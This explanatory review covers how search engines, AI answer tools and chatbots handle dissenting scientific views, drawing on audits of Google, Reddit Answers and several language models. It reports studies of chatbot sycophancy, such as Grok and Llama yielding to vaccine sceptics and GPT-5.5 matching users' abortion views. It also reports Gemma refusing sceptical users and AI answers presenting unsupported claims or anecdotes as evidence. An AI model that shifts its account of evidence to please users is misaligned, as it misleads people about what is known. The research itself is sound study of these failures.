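Outside researchers can't see Google's ratings or signals, so they compare the content Google could return with what it does return. Poudel, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this for social media in *Digital Gatekeepers*. They had nearly every public Reddit post and comment from January 2023, about 290 million, and nearly every tweet from one day in September 2022, about 375 million. They searched Google for 1,000 keywords, ranging from rare to common, and restricted the results to Reddit or Twitter and to the same dates. Then they compared the subreddits and hashtags in the results with those in the full data.

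| | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Communities or hashtags in the full data | 336,949 | 3,014,574 |
| Number that appeared in Google's results | 35,094 | 21,920 |
| Variation in Google's results that activity explains | 42% | 21% |
| Difference in rank order (random comparison: about 0.30) | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The last row uses a measure that is 0 when two ranked lists are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Google's selection therefore differed from the full data much more than it would by chance. Google favoured busy communities, and the same researchers had earlier found that it also favours Reddit posts with more upvotes. A view that Reddit users have voted down may therefore be harder to find on Google too.

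Poudel and colleagues report that Google under-represented conspiracy theories, along with pornography, advertising and cryptocurrency. But they give no separate figure for conspiracy communities, and most of the subreddits they list as most under-represented are sexual. On their map of subreddits grouped by subject, those about politics and COVID-19 were less likely to appear in Google's results, while those about health appeared prominently. This looks more like a filter on troublesome subjects than on medicine in general.

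The study can't show why Google left these communities out. Private subreddits and those Reddit had banned by March 2023 were less likely to appear, and Google may have had no access to many of them. The missing subreddits also contained more toxic language, so a filter against abuse or pornography could have removed some conspiracy forums regardless of their claims. Google also under-represented r/AskReddit, a huge general forum, and a hashtag about Mahsa Amini, an Iranian woman who had died days earlier after refusing to wear a headscarf, neither of which is related to scientific dissent. Searches for a thousand keywords couldn't have reached every community, so many may be missing simply because they didn't match.

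A 2020 study by Pietro Ghezzi and colleagues examined a topic closer to contested science. They searched for "vaccines autism" in English, Spanish, Italian and French on several search engines and read the first 30 results from each. Google.com returned no anti-vaccine pages, but such pages made up as much as 10% of the results on some local versions of Google. On Bing, Yahoo and several smaller engines, they often made up between 10% and 53%.

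Google.com's results matched the evidence on vaccines and autism better than its competitors' did. It achieved this accuracy by showing almost nothing from the side that claims a link. This is weak evidence of how Google handles open disputes, where leaving out one side would be a fault.

Critics of Google often rely on what happened to particular sites. Mind Matters (2025), published by the Discovery Institute, a think tank that promotes intelligent design, calls Google's quality standards a "fig leaf" for bias against alternative health sites. It says Google downranked Joseph Mercola, a prominent critic of vaccines, by 99%. But Google openly tells its raters to prefer medical consensus, so it is hard to see what bias the standards conceal. Even a 99% drop might mean only that Google's software applied the standards in its rater manual.

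An audit could check how far Google demoted the pages on Mercola's site that give advice most doctors would accept, for instance about exercise. If those pages fell as far as the others, Google was penalising the whole site and not only its disputed claims. The audit could also check whether equally badly sourced sites that support the consensus kept their places. If they did, Google was excusing poor quality in sites that agree with the consensus, which would be a stronger charge than the one Mind Matters makes.

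### Data voids

Ranking software can only sort pages that exist. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for searches that turn up few or no reliable pages. Google tells raters in its manual that some searches have no very helpful results because nobody has published any, and that fact-checkers can't always keep up with new theories.

Imagine a supplement seller invents a condition called "arterial fog" and publishes 20 articles about it. Cardiologists have never heard of the term, so none has written a page explaining that it is meaningless. Someone who searches for "how to prevent heart disease" gets pages from hospitals and medical charities, but someone who searches for "arterial fog" gets the seller's articles, because there is no expert page for Google to rank above them. The same thing happens for a few hours or days after a false news story appears, until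 someone checks it.

In a data void, Google's results favour the dissenting view. The people affected have often just come across a strange claim and want to check it, as media literacy teachers advise. Nieman Lab describes the usual advice as opening new tabs to look for confirmation or debunking.

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this by asking 3,006 people to judge the accuracy of recent news stories and encouraging some of them to search online first. Those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. The increase is relative, so if 30 in 100 people would believe a false story without searching, about 36 would believe it after a search. Four further experiments gave consistent results.

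The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned lower-quality pages, as would be expected if data voids caused it. But the researchers controlled only who was encouraged to search, not what people typed. Someone already inclined to believe a story may copy its headline into the search box and get more articles from similar sites, so the quality of the results may partly depend on what the searcher was already inclined to believe.

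Aslett and colleagues report that searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, but evidence of an effect for true stories from mainstream sources was inconsistent. Searching doesn't seem to simply make people more gullible, since some of what they came to believe was correct. It may increase belief by showing people that a story they doubted also appears on other sites, which is weak evidence when those sites copy one another.

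*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite. Its 104 participants rated the credibility of misleading videos, searched online, and rated the videos again. Their average score for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and they also found the speakers less credible. Some of the drop may have come from having longer to think. But the supply of reliable pages could also explain why the two studies differ. Doctors, journalists and health agencies had written a great deal about COVID-19, whereas Aslett's participants were checking stories that had only just come out.

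A preference for consensus works best against well-known dissenting claims that experts have already answered in public, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. It helps least with new claims, where readers need the most help. Google could show a warning when it has few reliable results, but experts would have to write the missing pages before Google could rank them highly.

### Does consensus ranking entrench mistakes?

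The main objection to Google's approach is that experts are sometimes wrong, and that ranking by consensus makes their errors harder to correct. If raters mark down a dissenting page, changes to the software push similar pages lower. Fewer people then read and link to those pages, which may lower them further because Google treats links as a signal of quality. A journalist or rater who later checks the question finds fewer dissenting pages than before and concludes that experts agree more than they do.

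This loop is plausible, but it probably does less damage to research than to public debate. Researchers mostly follow new work through journals, conferences and colleagues, so a good argument can still reach them even if it ranks low in a general search engine. Patients, reporters and politicians depend on Google much more, so a mistaken consensus could last longer in clinics and newspapers than among specialists who already question it.

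Google's defenders can reply that some view has to come first on a results page. Ordering pages by popularity, age or the number of matching words would also hide some views, for worse reasons. Suppose medical experts are right 95 times in 100 when they broadly agree. Putting their view first would then mislead readers on five questions in 100, compared with 50 if a coin toss decided between the consensus and its opposite.

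That is a strong argument for putting the consensus first, but a much weaker one for putting every dissenting page on the fifth page of results. Google could give experts the top three places and the best-argued objection the fourth, where readers would find it on the five questions where the consensus is wrong. This would create some false balance on the other 95. For questions without a single right answer, Google already tells raters that results should come from a variety of perspectives.

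The 95% figure is also an average. Expert agreement on whether smoking causes cancer rests on decades of evidence, while agreement on a virus discovered last year may rest on a few early studies and be right only 70% of the time. Google's phrase "well-established" is meant to separate the two, so the argument again depends on how well raters, and the software that learns from them, can tell them apart.

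Critics would have to show that Google ranks dissenting pages below consensus pages of similar quality on questions that were open at the time. They would also need to count how often the demoted views later proved right and how often they didn't, because a few vindicated dissenters can't show that the ranking does more harm than good. Where medical advice has been reversed, archived search results could help show whether Google prolonged the experts' error by favouring the old advice long after professional bodies had dropped it, or only repeated the error until about the time they did.

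Defenders would have to show that consensus-ranked results leave people with more accurate beliefs than a more varied page does, on open disputes as well as settled ones. They would also need evidence that raters recognise open disputes. Google could test that fairly cheaply by giving raters pages on questions where specialists have been surveyed and comparing the raters' view of the consensus with the survey.

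## AI answers built from web pages and forum posts

Generative search gives readers one AI-written answer instead of a list of links. The answer usually links to its sources, but readers rarely open them. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in 1% of visits.

A list of search results also shows disagreement that a single answer can hide. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, using questions that could be answered yes, no or mixed. Google's first ten results all gave the same kind of answer for only 16% of the questions. Five AI systems each gave a single answer, which was mixed 26% of the time. Some of the disagreement among Google's results probably came from pages that were wrong or irrelevant,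 since the questions included simple factual ones, such as whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre.

### Where a view can drop out

Generative search retrieves documents, selects material from them and writes an answer. A view left out at one stage usually can't return later, unless the model learned about it in training.

Some AI systems answer some questions without searching the web. In tests by Kirsten and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o with optional search cited no web pages for the typical question, while AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its links, typically cited nine. When a system does search, a minority view can be left out of the answer because few pages state it or because those pages match the question poorly.

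During selection, the system picks passages or comments from what it has retrieved. It may include a page that argues for a minority view among its sources but not use the relevant paragraph.

When writing a response, a model may favor whichever answer more documents support. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) tested this with 200 questions that each had two correct answers. One answer always had a single supporting document, and the other had one, two or three. All the documents were accurate and relevant. As the imbalance grew, standard systems became more likely to leave out the answer with only one document. A system in which a separate AI agent argued for each document handled the imbalance better.

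Counting documents can also help a bad minority view. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) points out that a majority vote among retrieved passages fails when misleading sources outnumber reliable ones. For example, the supplement seller's 20 articles about "arterial fog" would easily win such a vote.

### Which comments Reddit Answers uses

Reddit Answers, a search tool launched in December 2024, answers questions using only Reddit posts and comments. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, asked it 10,000 questions three times each. They used a language model to shorten real posts into search queries, 500 from each of 20 subreddits about money, work, health, law, technology and family life. They then collected the full threads behind the 30,000 answers. The threads contained 14.68 million comments.

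The questions were requests for advice or support, such as "What's helped the most with your health anxiety?" Some were medical, but the researchers didn't choose them to cover scientific disagreements. The audit therefore shows how Reddit Answers treats unpopular comments in general, but it didn't directly test how the tool treats dissent on science.

The researchers compared comments within the same thread, which share a subject and an audience. The table shows how the odds of selection changed with each feature.

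| Feature of the comment | Odds of selection, multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Score one standard deviation higher within the thread | 2.88 |
| Contains an outside link | 2.25 |
| Replies to the post itself, not to another comment | 1.97 |
| One standard deviation longer | 1.79 |
| One standard deviation more formal | 1.49 |
| One standard deviation more about personal experience | 0.79 |
| Carries Reddit's "controversial" flag | 0.74 |
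| Posted one standard deviation later | 0.73 |

The typical selected comment scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread, while the typical rejected one scored higher than 45%. Selected comments also appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest.

Unpopular comments, those with a score of zero or below, made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected. Selected comments were also about a sixth as likely to carry the "controversial" flag, which Reddit gives to comments that attract many votes both ways. Low scores and poor positions seem to explain most of that gap, because the flag lowered the odds of selection by only 26% after the researchers adjusted for them.

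An author's reputation affected selection mainly through votes. Authors whose comments were selected had about twice the karma of others in the same thread, but karma had no clear overall effect on selection. Comments by moderators had 22% lower odds of selection. Votes, karma and moderator status don't measure expertise, so a specialist whose comment is downvoted has no obvious advantage over other downvoted commenters.

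The software may be responding to how clear and direct an answer is rather than to its votes. Such answers attract upvotes, and a good search tool should pick them regardless of score. When the researchers looked only at direct replies to the post, the effect of score hardly changed, at 2.86. That rules out the explanation that low-scoring comments are mostly side conversations, but direct replies can still differ in how well they answer the question.

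The findings on style are more robust. An unmeasured factor would have to be about six times as strong as the measured ones to explain away the disadvantage of personal experience, and 2.7 times as strong to explain away the advantage of formal writing.

### How an early vote can reach the answer

If high scores do help a comment get into an AI answer, early votes can affect people who never see the thread. Glenski and Weninger found that randomly cast downvotes on Reddit lowered comments' final scores. If a thread's comments are spread evenly from the lowest score to the highest, one standard deviation is about 29 percentage points. Early downvotes that push a comment down by that much, such as from the 80th percentile to the 51st, would cut its odds of selection to roughly a third of what they were. Someone who reads the answer a year later can't see that this happened and is unlikely to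 find the comment and upvote it.

Goyal and colleagues also checked how often Reddit Answers retrieved the post from which they had written each question. A post with ten times the score had about 64% higher odds of retrieval in the larger subreddits and about 42% higher odds in the smaller ones. A dissenter's view may therefore be excluded at two stages, when a downvoted post isn't retrieved and when a downvoted comment isn't selected. This inference combines an experiment on votes with correlations from the audit, because nobody has followed a randomly cast vote into an AI answer.

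AI answers draw on many communities, which could weaken the effect. A typical answer used posts from about seven subreddits, and fewer than a fifth of the posts came from the one where the question had appeared. A view voted down in one subreddit could still reach the answer through another where it is popular. But for questions from the smaller subreddits, about two-thirds of the retrieved posts came from larger ones, so someone with a question for a small specialist forum may instead get the opinions of a general audience.

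### The same question with different sources

Reddit Answers often used different posts when the researchers repeated a question about five hours later. The two runs used exactly the same posts for 41.8% of questions from the larger subreddits and 24.6% from the smaller ones. When the posts were identical, the answers usually had almost the same text (89.6% of such pairs from the larger subreddits). When the posts differed, only one of 8,657 pairs did. Nearly all the variation therefore came from which posts were retrieved.

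The answers stayed similar in overall meaning even when their sources changed. That doesn't show whether they kept the same minority views, since an answer could lose one dissenting sentence and still closely resemble the earlier version.

Other systems sometimes changed their conclusions when Kirsten and colleagues repeated the questions five minutes later, with randomness turned down where possible. Depending on the system, 9% to 27% of answers switched between yes, no and mixed. A person who asks once about a disputed treatment and finds their view missing can't tell whether the system always leaves it out.

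### From personal experience to general advice

Reddit Answers removes most signs that a claim came from one person's experience. In a sample of 1,000 questions, words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments but only 0.06% of those in the answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, which answered the same questions from the web, also used far fewer of these words than the comments did.

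An AI answer that draws on forum posts can work for or against a dissenting view. Suppose a patient writes, "I stopped taking statins and my leg pain went away." If the answer leaves this out, readers lose a report of a possible side effect. If the answer turns it into "Stopping statins may relieve leg pain," one person's story can look like medical evidence. Goyal and colleagues call this "evidentiary flattening". They found that comments about personal experience were less likely to be selected, but they didn't measure how often the selected comments gained authority this way.

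Reddit Answers used more cautious language than the comments it quoted, with 17% more hedging words and 14% fewer words of certainty. However, in a sample of 2,000 claims from its answers, two automated checkers both flagged 8.7% as unsupported by the comments, and at least one flagged 31.1%. Readers who want to know what Reddit users said can check the quoted comments.

### Fewer forums and less hedging

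Some AI systems that search the whole web rarely cite Reddit. When Goyal and colleagues gave their 1,000 questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, only 18 of the 4,932 citations pointed to Reddit. Official and medical sites, such as those of the CDC and Britain's National Health Service, were cited much more often.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in a broader comparison. They ran 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, through four AI systems and ordinary Google Search. They recorded the kinds of site each system cited and measured the proportion of tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", in the AI answers.

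| | Social media and forums, share of citations | Tentative words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google Search | 13.4% | Not measured |
| GPT-4o-mini without search | No citations | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with search | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Google AI Overviews | 8.5% | 1.0% |
| Perplexity, using a Grok model | 0.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-4o-mini used 40% less tentative language with search than without it. Compared with the same model without search, AI Overviews used 60% less and Perplexity only about 13% less. Words of certainty such as "always" were also rarer, by 30% in GPT-4o-mini with search and 50% in AI Overviews, although the researchers say that search removes hedging while preserving confident language. Tentative words fell further, so the answers were somewhat more assertive.

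The 60% figure may be too high. Google produced an overview for only 57.8% of the queries, yet the language comparison covers 33,000 responses, 11,000 for each of three systems. If missing overviews were counted as answers with no tentative words, they would lower Google's average. On technology and travel, where overviews were rarest, AI Overviews hedged much less than GPT-4o-mini with search. On education, history and business, where overviews were common, the two hedged about equally. The 40% figure doesn't have this problem, since GPT-4o-mini answered every query.

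AI Overviews also made less use of the forums they did cite. The researchers measured how much each cited page supported the claims in a summary, and forum pages scored 22 percentage points lower than the average source cited in the same summary. Short pages had a similar disadvantage, but it largely disappeared when the researchers scored the pages another way, so the original scoring method may explain part of the forum gap.

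These results describe old systems. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024 and is several generations behind current models. It wrote more formally than Reddit users, while GPT-5, released a year later, already wrote less formally than they did. The queries date from about 2018.

### Different sources within Google

Google's products draw on very different pages. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running 11,500 queries through Google Search, AI Overviews and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model in December 2025. Each returned about nine sources per query.

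| Pair of systems | Overlap in sources | Roughly how many in common |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search and AI Overviews | 0.18 | 3 |
| Google Search and Gemini | 0.16 | 3 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 | 2 |

The overlap is the number of pages that two lists share, divided by the number of distinct pages across both. Two identical searches gave an overlap of 0.78 on Google Search, 0.66 on AI Overviews and 0.46 on Gemini, so chance doesn't explain most of the difference between the products.

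Low overlap isn't evidence of suppression, though. In a smaller test, Google's ordinary results overlapped even less with Bing's than with either AI system's sources. An AI Overview that omits one dissenting page may cite an equally dissenting one instead.

Some sources are missing from AI answers because their owners block AI systems from using them. Gemini never cited Nature, Wiley or ScienceDirect, although Google Search and AI Overviews each used them for at least 20 queries. All three sites block the crawler that lets Gemini use their content. This excludes both orthodox and dissenting research, but it could still distort Gemini's account of a dispute if one side publishes mainly in journals that Gemini can't use.

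The systems also differed in how often they took sides. On 1,000 debate questions, 33.4% of AI Overviews opened with an affirmative or negative answer, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's responses. One question asked whether people should eat less meat to limit global warming, which combines climate science with a judgement about how much to ask of people. A reader who stops after an overview's first sentence will miss any opposing view it presents later.

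### Minority opinions in summaries

Even when a model is given every opinion, it may represent minority views less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on writing summaries like those a government might want after a public consultation. For its study of minorities, it collected 1,000 written opinions on US tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. The participants were recruited in the United States and were not responding to a real consultation. They said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's.

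The researchers had trained a separate model on human ratings to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary captured each person's opinion. Opinions from people who said they held a minority view scored lower across all the models, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, whether or not the people who wrote them saw their views as minority ones. These opinions scored about 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

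The gaps are small but consistent, and they don't necessarily show hostility to minority views. A short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave something out, and rare points are an obvious choice. Many people who described their own view as a minority one also gave vague answers, such as that they weren't sure and needed more data, and these are hard to represent. The judge model's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), so a difference of 0.02 is weak evidence by itself.

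In contested science, omitting rare arguments from AI answers could matter more than omitting rare conclusions. The software grouped the tariff opinions by stance and looked for unusual reasoning within each group. A model could accurately report that some researchers doubt a treatment but omit an argument that specialists find hard to answer.

### Bias, quality control or both

A system that cites fewer forums might be filtering out poor sources. For a question about a drug's side effects, a hospital's page is usually a better source than a stranger's comment. Dropping forums also removes many comments that support the consensus, so it doesn't in itself favour a position.

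Selecting sources for quality can still hurt one side more. A view that most institutions reject will appear less often on institutional sites, and its supporters may rely on forums and personal blogs, so a decision meant to improve quality can also reduce dissent. Dissenting specialists who publish in journals would be less affected, provided the AI system can use the journals.

The evidence on whether AI search favours authorities is mixed. GPT-4o-mini drew heavily on encyclopedias and news agencies, but Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than ordinary Google Search to cite government sites, educational sites and popular sites in general. Huang and colleagues also found that the AI answers drew slightly less on government pages than on their other sources. A system that hid dissent by deferring to officials would probably show the opposite pattern.

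Less hedging is similarly ambiguous. Many of the 2018 queries had simple answers that a search could settle, such as a date, and these need no "perhaps". Hedging on settled findings is also inaccurate, since "smoking may cause lung cancer" understates the evidence. But if models hedge as little on open disputes, their answers could present the larger camp's position as fact. Neither study separates these cases.

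The evidence for viewpoint bias is therefore weak so far. There is better evidence that these systems give more prominence to views that already have more votes or appear in more documents. This can hide a sound minority view even when no one has targeted it.

### A test on disputed science

A direct test would start with scientific questions on which researchers have recently surveyed specialists. Some questions should be settled and others open, with perhaps 30% of specialists holding the minority view. Reviewers would collect pages from both sides and grade their evidence and sourcing, ideally without seeing each page's conclusion. Researchers would then measure how often an AI system used each kind of page.

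The table gives invented rates for three possible outcomes.

| Pages used by the AI system | Quality control only | Viewpoint bias only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-sourced, majority view | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Poorly sourced, majority view | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Well-sourced, minority view | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Poorly sourced, minority view | 20% | 20% | 7% |

As with removed posts, each side's total could mislead, so the comparison that matters is between well-sourced pages from opposite sides.

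Researchers would need to ask many questions and repeat each one many times. If a page appears in about half of the answers to a question, asking it 20 times would measure that rate only to within about 22 percentage points.

To find out where a view was lost, researchers could give a model a fixed set of documents and change only the instructions. *ConflictScore* (2026) uses two suitable instructions, one to write a short report from the documents and another that adds a request to hedge and consider all perspectives. If the minority view appeared only under the second instruction, the model had left it out while writing. If the view appeared under both but was missing from the public system's answers, retrieval or selection would be the more likely cause.

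Researchers would also have to judge the finished answer against the survey. For debate questions, *DeepTRACE* (2025) counts an answer as one-sided unless it includes statements for both sides, and counts a one-sided answer as overconfident if it is strongly confident. This simple measure would work for an open dispute but would penalise a correct answer about vaccines and autism. Researchers would get a better measure by asking people who had read the answer to estimate how many specialists held each view, then comparing their estimates with the survey.

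Outside researchers could run most of this test, but they can usually see only the pages an answer cites, not those a commercial system retrieved and rejected.

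## Chatbots answering sceptical questions about science

A person who doubts a scientific finding can argue with a chatbot, but not with a page of search results. They may mention their doubts before asking anything, object to the reply and ask again. The chatbot can adapt each answer to what they have told it, so two people with the same question may get different accounts of the evidence without knowing it.

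### How a model comes to favour a position

The language model behind a chatbot first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. It reproduces a position more easily if that text contains it often. But the amount written about a position is a poor measure of its support among experts. A popular health myth may appear on thousands of web pages, while a dispute among a few dozen specialists may be covered in only a handful of papers.

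Developers then use human feedback to make the model a better assistant. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the usual method. People rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the chatbot can learn to agree with its users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

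Rewarding agreement can also remove minority views from the answers altogether, as Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, show with a short proof. Suppose a share p of users hold the majority view. The model doesn't know what a particular user believes, and gives the majority view with probability q. Its chance of matching the user is:

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

A model rewarded for matching users' views does best by never giving the minority view, however small the majority. If 70% of users hold the majority view, a model that always gives that view matches the user 70% of the time, while a model that gives it 70% of the time matches the user 58% of the time. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 and three Llama models to answer survey questions on abortion and immigration as members of various demographic groups, and found that the models' answers varied much less than those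 of real respondents.

The proof applies better to training on human feedback than to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The model does best at that stage by giving each continuation its actual frequency, so a view expressed 30% of the time would stay at 30%. Raters may reward accuracy as well as agreement, particularly on scientific questions.

Developers also write policies about which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion, and raters apply them. After training, a company can add instructions or a filter that blocks some requests. It may also want the model to refuse certain questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as a goal. Timoneda argues that a direct answer on a divisive subject risks such harm because anyone can quote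 it as the company's position. A refusal avoids that risk but is less helpful to the user. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these influences produced a particular answer.

### Stating a consensus, omitting a view and yielding to the user

Whether a chatbot is being unfair when it disagrees with a sceptic depends on the evidence, though the sceptic may feel suppressed either way. A chatbot that says vaccines don't cause autism is reporting a settled finding. If it said with the same certainty that COVID-19 spread to people from animals, it would leave out the possibility of a laboratory leak, which the World Health Organization's scientific advisers have not ruled out.

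A chatbot can also change its account of the evidence to suit a user, even without agreeing with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who has read that vaccines cause autism and asks how. In the bad reply, the chatbot mentions various theories and calls the science "complex and still debated". It never endorses the claim, but the user will come away thinking that scientists are divided. In the good reply, it explains that scientists strongly reject the link and that the original study was fraudulent, then offers to go through why the claim fails or what researchers know about the causes of autism.

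Researchers can test whether a chatbot yields to users' opinions by asking it the same question while posing as users with different opinions. This method won't reveal that a chatbot omits a minority position some specialists still hold if it does so for every user. To find such omissions, researchers need an outside benchmark, such as a survey of specialists.

### Three small models and a doubtful user

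*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether models back down on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. It used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which are small enough for researchers to run and examine themselves. Some prompts concerned facts that the model should state clearly, such as that human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950. In others, the user asserted a common myth that the model should correct.

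Cheon wrote each prompt in five wordings and presented the user as neutral, concerned about the issue, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The concerned user served as a control, to check whether the models were reacting to doubt or to any sign of strong feeling. Cheon reports a total of 135,000 responses, but the breakdown in the paper (three models, three subjects and 22,500 conditions) multiplies to 202,500.

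An AI judge scored each response from 0 to 3 for loyalty to the consensus and for false balance, but nearly all the responses got almost perfect scores. Cheon therefore relied on counts of phrases that assert a consensus, phrases that hedge, and phrases that present two sides as equal.

On climate, none of the models moved away from the scientific consensus when the user was sceptical. Llama's rate of consensus language rose from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one, while its hedging and false balance hardly changed. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054 and its tone softened. Mistral's rate rose by only 0.002. A concerned user had almost no effect on any of the models, so Llama and Qwen seem to have been responding to doubt.

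Llama's results were more worrying for vaccines than for climate. When the user was strongly sceptical, Llama's consensus language rose by 0.049 on factual prompts about vaccines, compared with 0.112 for climate. On vaccine myths it fell by 0.050, whereas on climate myths it rose by 0.133. Llama therefore used less consensus language to correct vaccine myths when the user seemed most likely to believe them. Qwen behaved almost the same on vaccine facts as on climate facts, so the weakness isn't common to all small models.

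Counting phrases is a crude way to measure a rebuttal. A reply that explains how researchers compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children may persuade a sceptic better than one that repeats "scientists agree", but it would score lower. Cheon checked the climate result by having a judge compare Llama's replies to neutral and strongly sceptical users. The judge found the reply to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, significantly more than half. Cheon reports no such comparison for vaccine myths, so the drop there could partly reflect a change of wording.

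Longer conversations changed the pattern again. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, Llama's statements of fact weakened by 0.38 points while its corrections of myths strengthened by 0.50. These changes largely offset each other in its overall average, which moved only from 2.63 to 2.54. Mistral became more assertive and Qwen less so. This part of the study used few prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

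Cheon also used a simple classifier to guess, from each model's internal activity, whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. It was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral's position held steady in single replies mainly because its internal activity barely reflected the doubt, and that this steadiness may not last. This is plausible, since Mistral's answers did change in longer conversations. But 72% is still better than chance, and an experiment to test whether the internal signal drives Llama's behaviour was inconclusive (p = 0.39).

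### Larger models and vaccine sceptics

Timoneda tested six newer systems available in July 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. A scripted user chatted about a subject, gradually revealed an opinion, asked the test question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The main experiment included 7,500 conversations, and a supplementary one on vaccine safety produced 5,400 answers.

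In the vaccine test, answers scored from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (matching the scientific consensus). Users fell into five groups, from strongly sceptical to strongly accepting. The middle column shows how far the average answer moved towards the consensus with each step from scepticism to acceptance, so a model that ignored the user's opinion would have a zero in that column.

| Model | First answer when the user gave no opinion | Change per step | Refusals |
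|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.00 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.00 | 0.61 | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.80 | 0.06 | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.62 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.44 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.98 | 0.70 | 0% |

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, yielded most clearly to sceptics. Its answers averaged 5.21 for strong sceptics and 3.71 for moderate ones. Oddly, the moderate sceptics got the less accurate answers, so Grok may have been responding to something in the script besides the strength of the user's doubt. Google's Gemma refused to answer strong sceptics 47% of the time, and hardly ever refused other users.

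Claude was less firm with users who gave no opinion than with everyone else, including strong sceptics, for whom its answers averaged at least 9.87. Any opinion about vaccines, for or against, seems to have led Claude to state the consensus more plainly.

GPT-5.5 alone scored the vaccine answers, including its own, so small differences between models mean little, but Grok's results are too far from the others for this to matter much. On climate change, where two AI judges scored the answers, Grok also accommodated sceptics the most, although by a smaller margin than on vaccines.

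The models behaved very differently on abortion, which has no scientifically settled answer. GPT-5.5 took a position 93% of the time, and its average score ranged from 8.40 for liberal users to 4.82 for conservative ones, on a scale where 10 means abortion should always be legal. The other five refused to take a position in 76% to 100% of their answers. If chatbots treat open scientific disputes the way they treated abortion, they may tell each user what that user already thinks, or decline to weigh the evidence. Neither Timoneda nor Cheon tested an open scientific dispute.

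### Default positions and the power of an argument

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) covered a wider range of questions and kept the user neutral. It used 107 public controversies from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with about 1,000 arguments people had written for either side. It told each model to choose a side and asked every question 90 times, using six wordings. Five models answered the full set and four others answered ten of the most divisive questions, but all nine models are now old.

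On 21 of the questions, all five models chose the same side at least 95% of the time. They were unanimous on climate change, but also on whether schools should require vaccination and whether a vegetarian diet is beneficial. The answer on school vaccination depends on how people weigh parents' choices against other children's safety, so agreement among vaccine scientists alone can't settle it.

The instructions ruled out a neutral answer, so a model with only a slight leaning towards one side could give that side's answer every time. The models' unanimity therefore doesn't show certainty. A user who asks once and gets a one-word answer can't tell whether it reflects a slight leaning or a settled finding.

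The researchers then supplied arguments with the question, either all on one side, split three to one, or evenly balanced. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers were evenly divided on whether to take down historic statues. They favoured removal every time when all the arguments were for it, and opposed it 97.2% of the time when all were against. With three arguments for removal and one against, the answers still favoured removal 93.3% of the time. With three against and one for, they opposed it only 59.4% of the time.

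One argument could sometimes outweigh all the others. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only criticism of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, its answers opposed the law every time. After the researchers added a single argument in favour, that fell to 6.7% of the time. The added argument may have let the model return to its default position. When a chatbot searches the web, the choice of sources could therefore decide the answer.

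Triedman and Shmatikov combine these shifts into an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100. The five models scored between 5.19 and 7.14 on the full set. These scores are low on a scale where a model could reach 100 only by abandoning its position completely whatever arguments it saw, including arguments that supported it. The researchers don't claim that a higher score is better. A model should change its answer when given good new evidence in an open dispute, but not at all when given three essays blaming vaccines for autism. Because the score is an average over 107 controversies, it can't show whether a model that changes its answers is using good judgement or being gullible.

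Refusals were also easy to undo. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time, but it stopped refusing once the researchers supplied arguments, even balanced ones.

### The same answer every time

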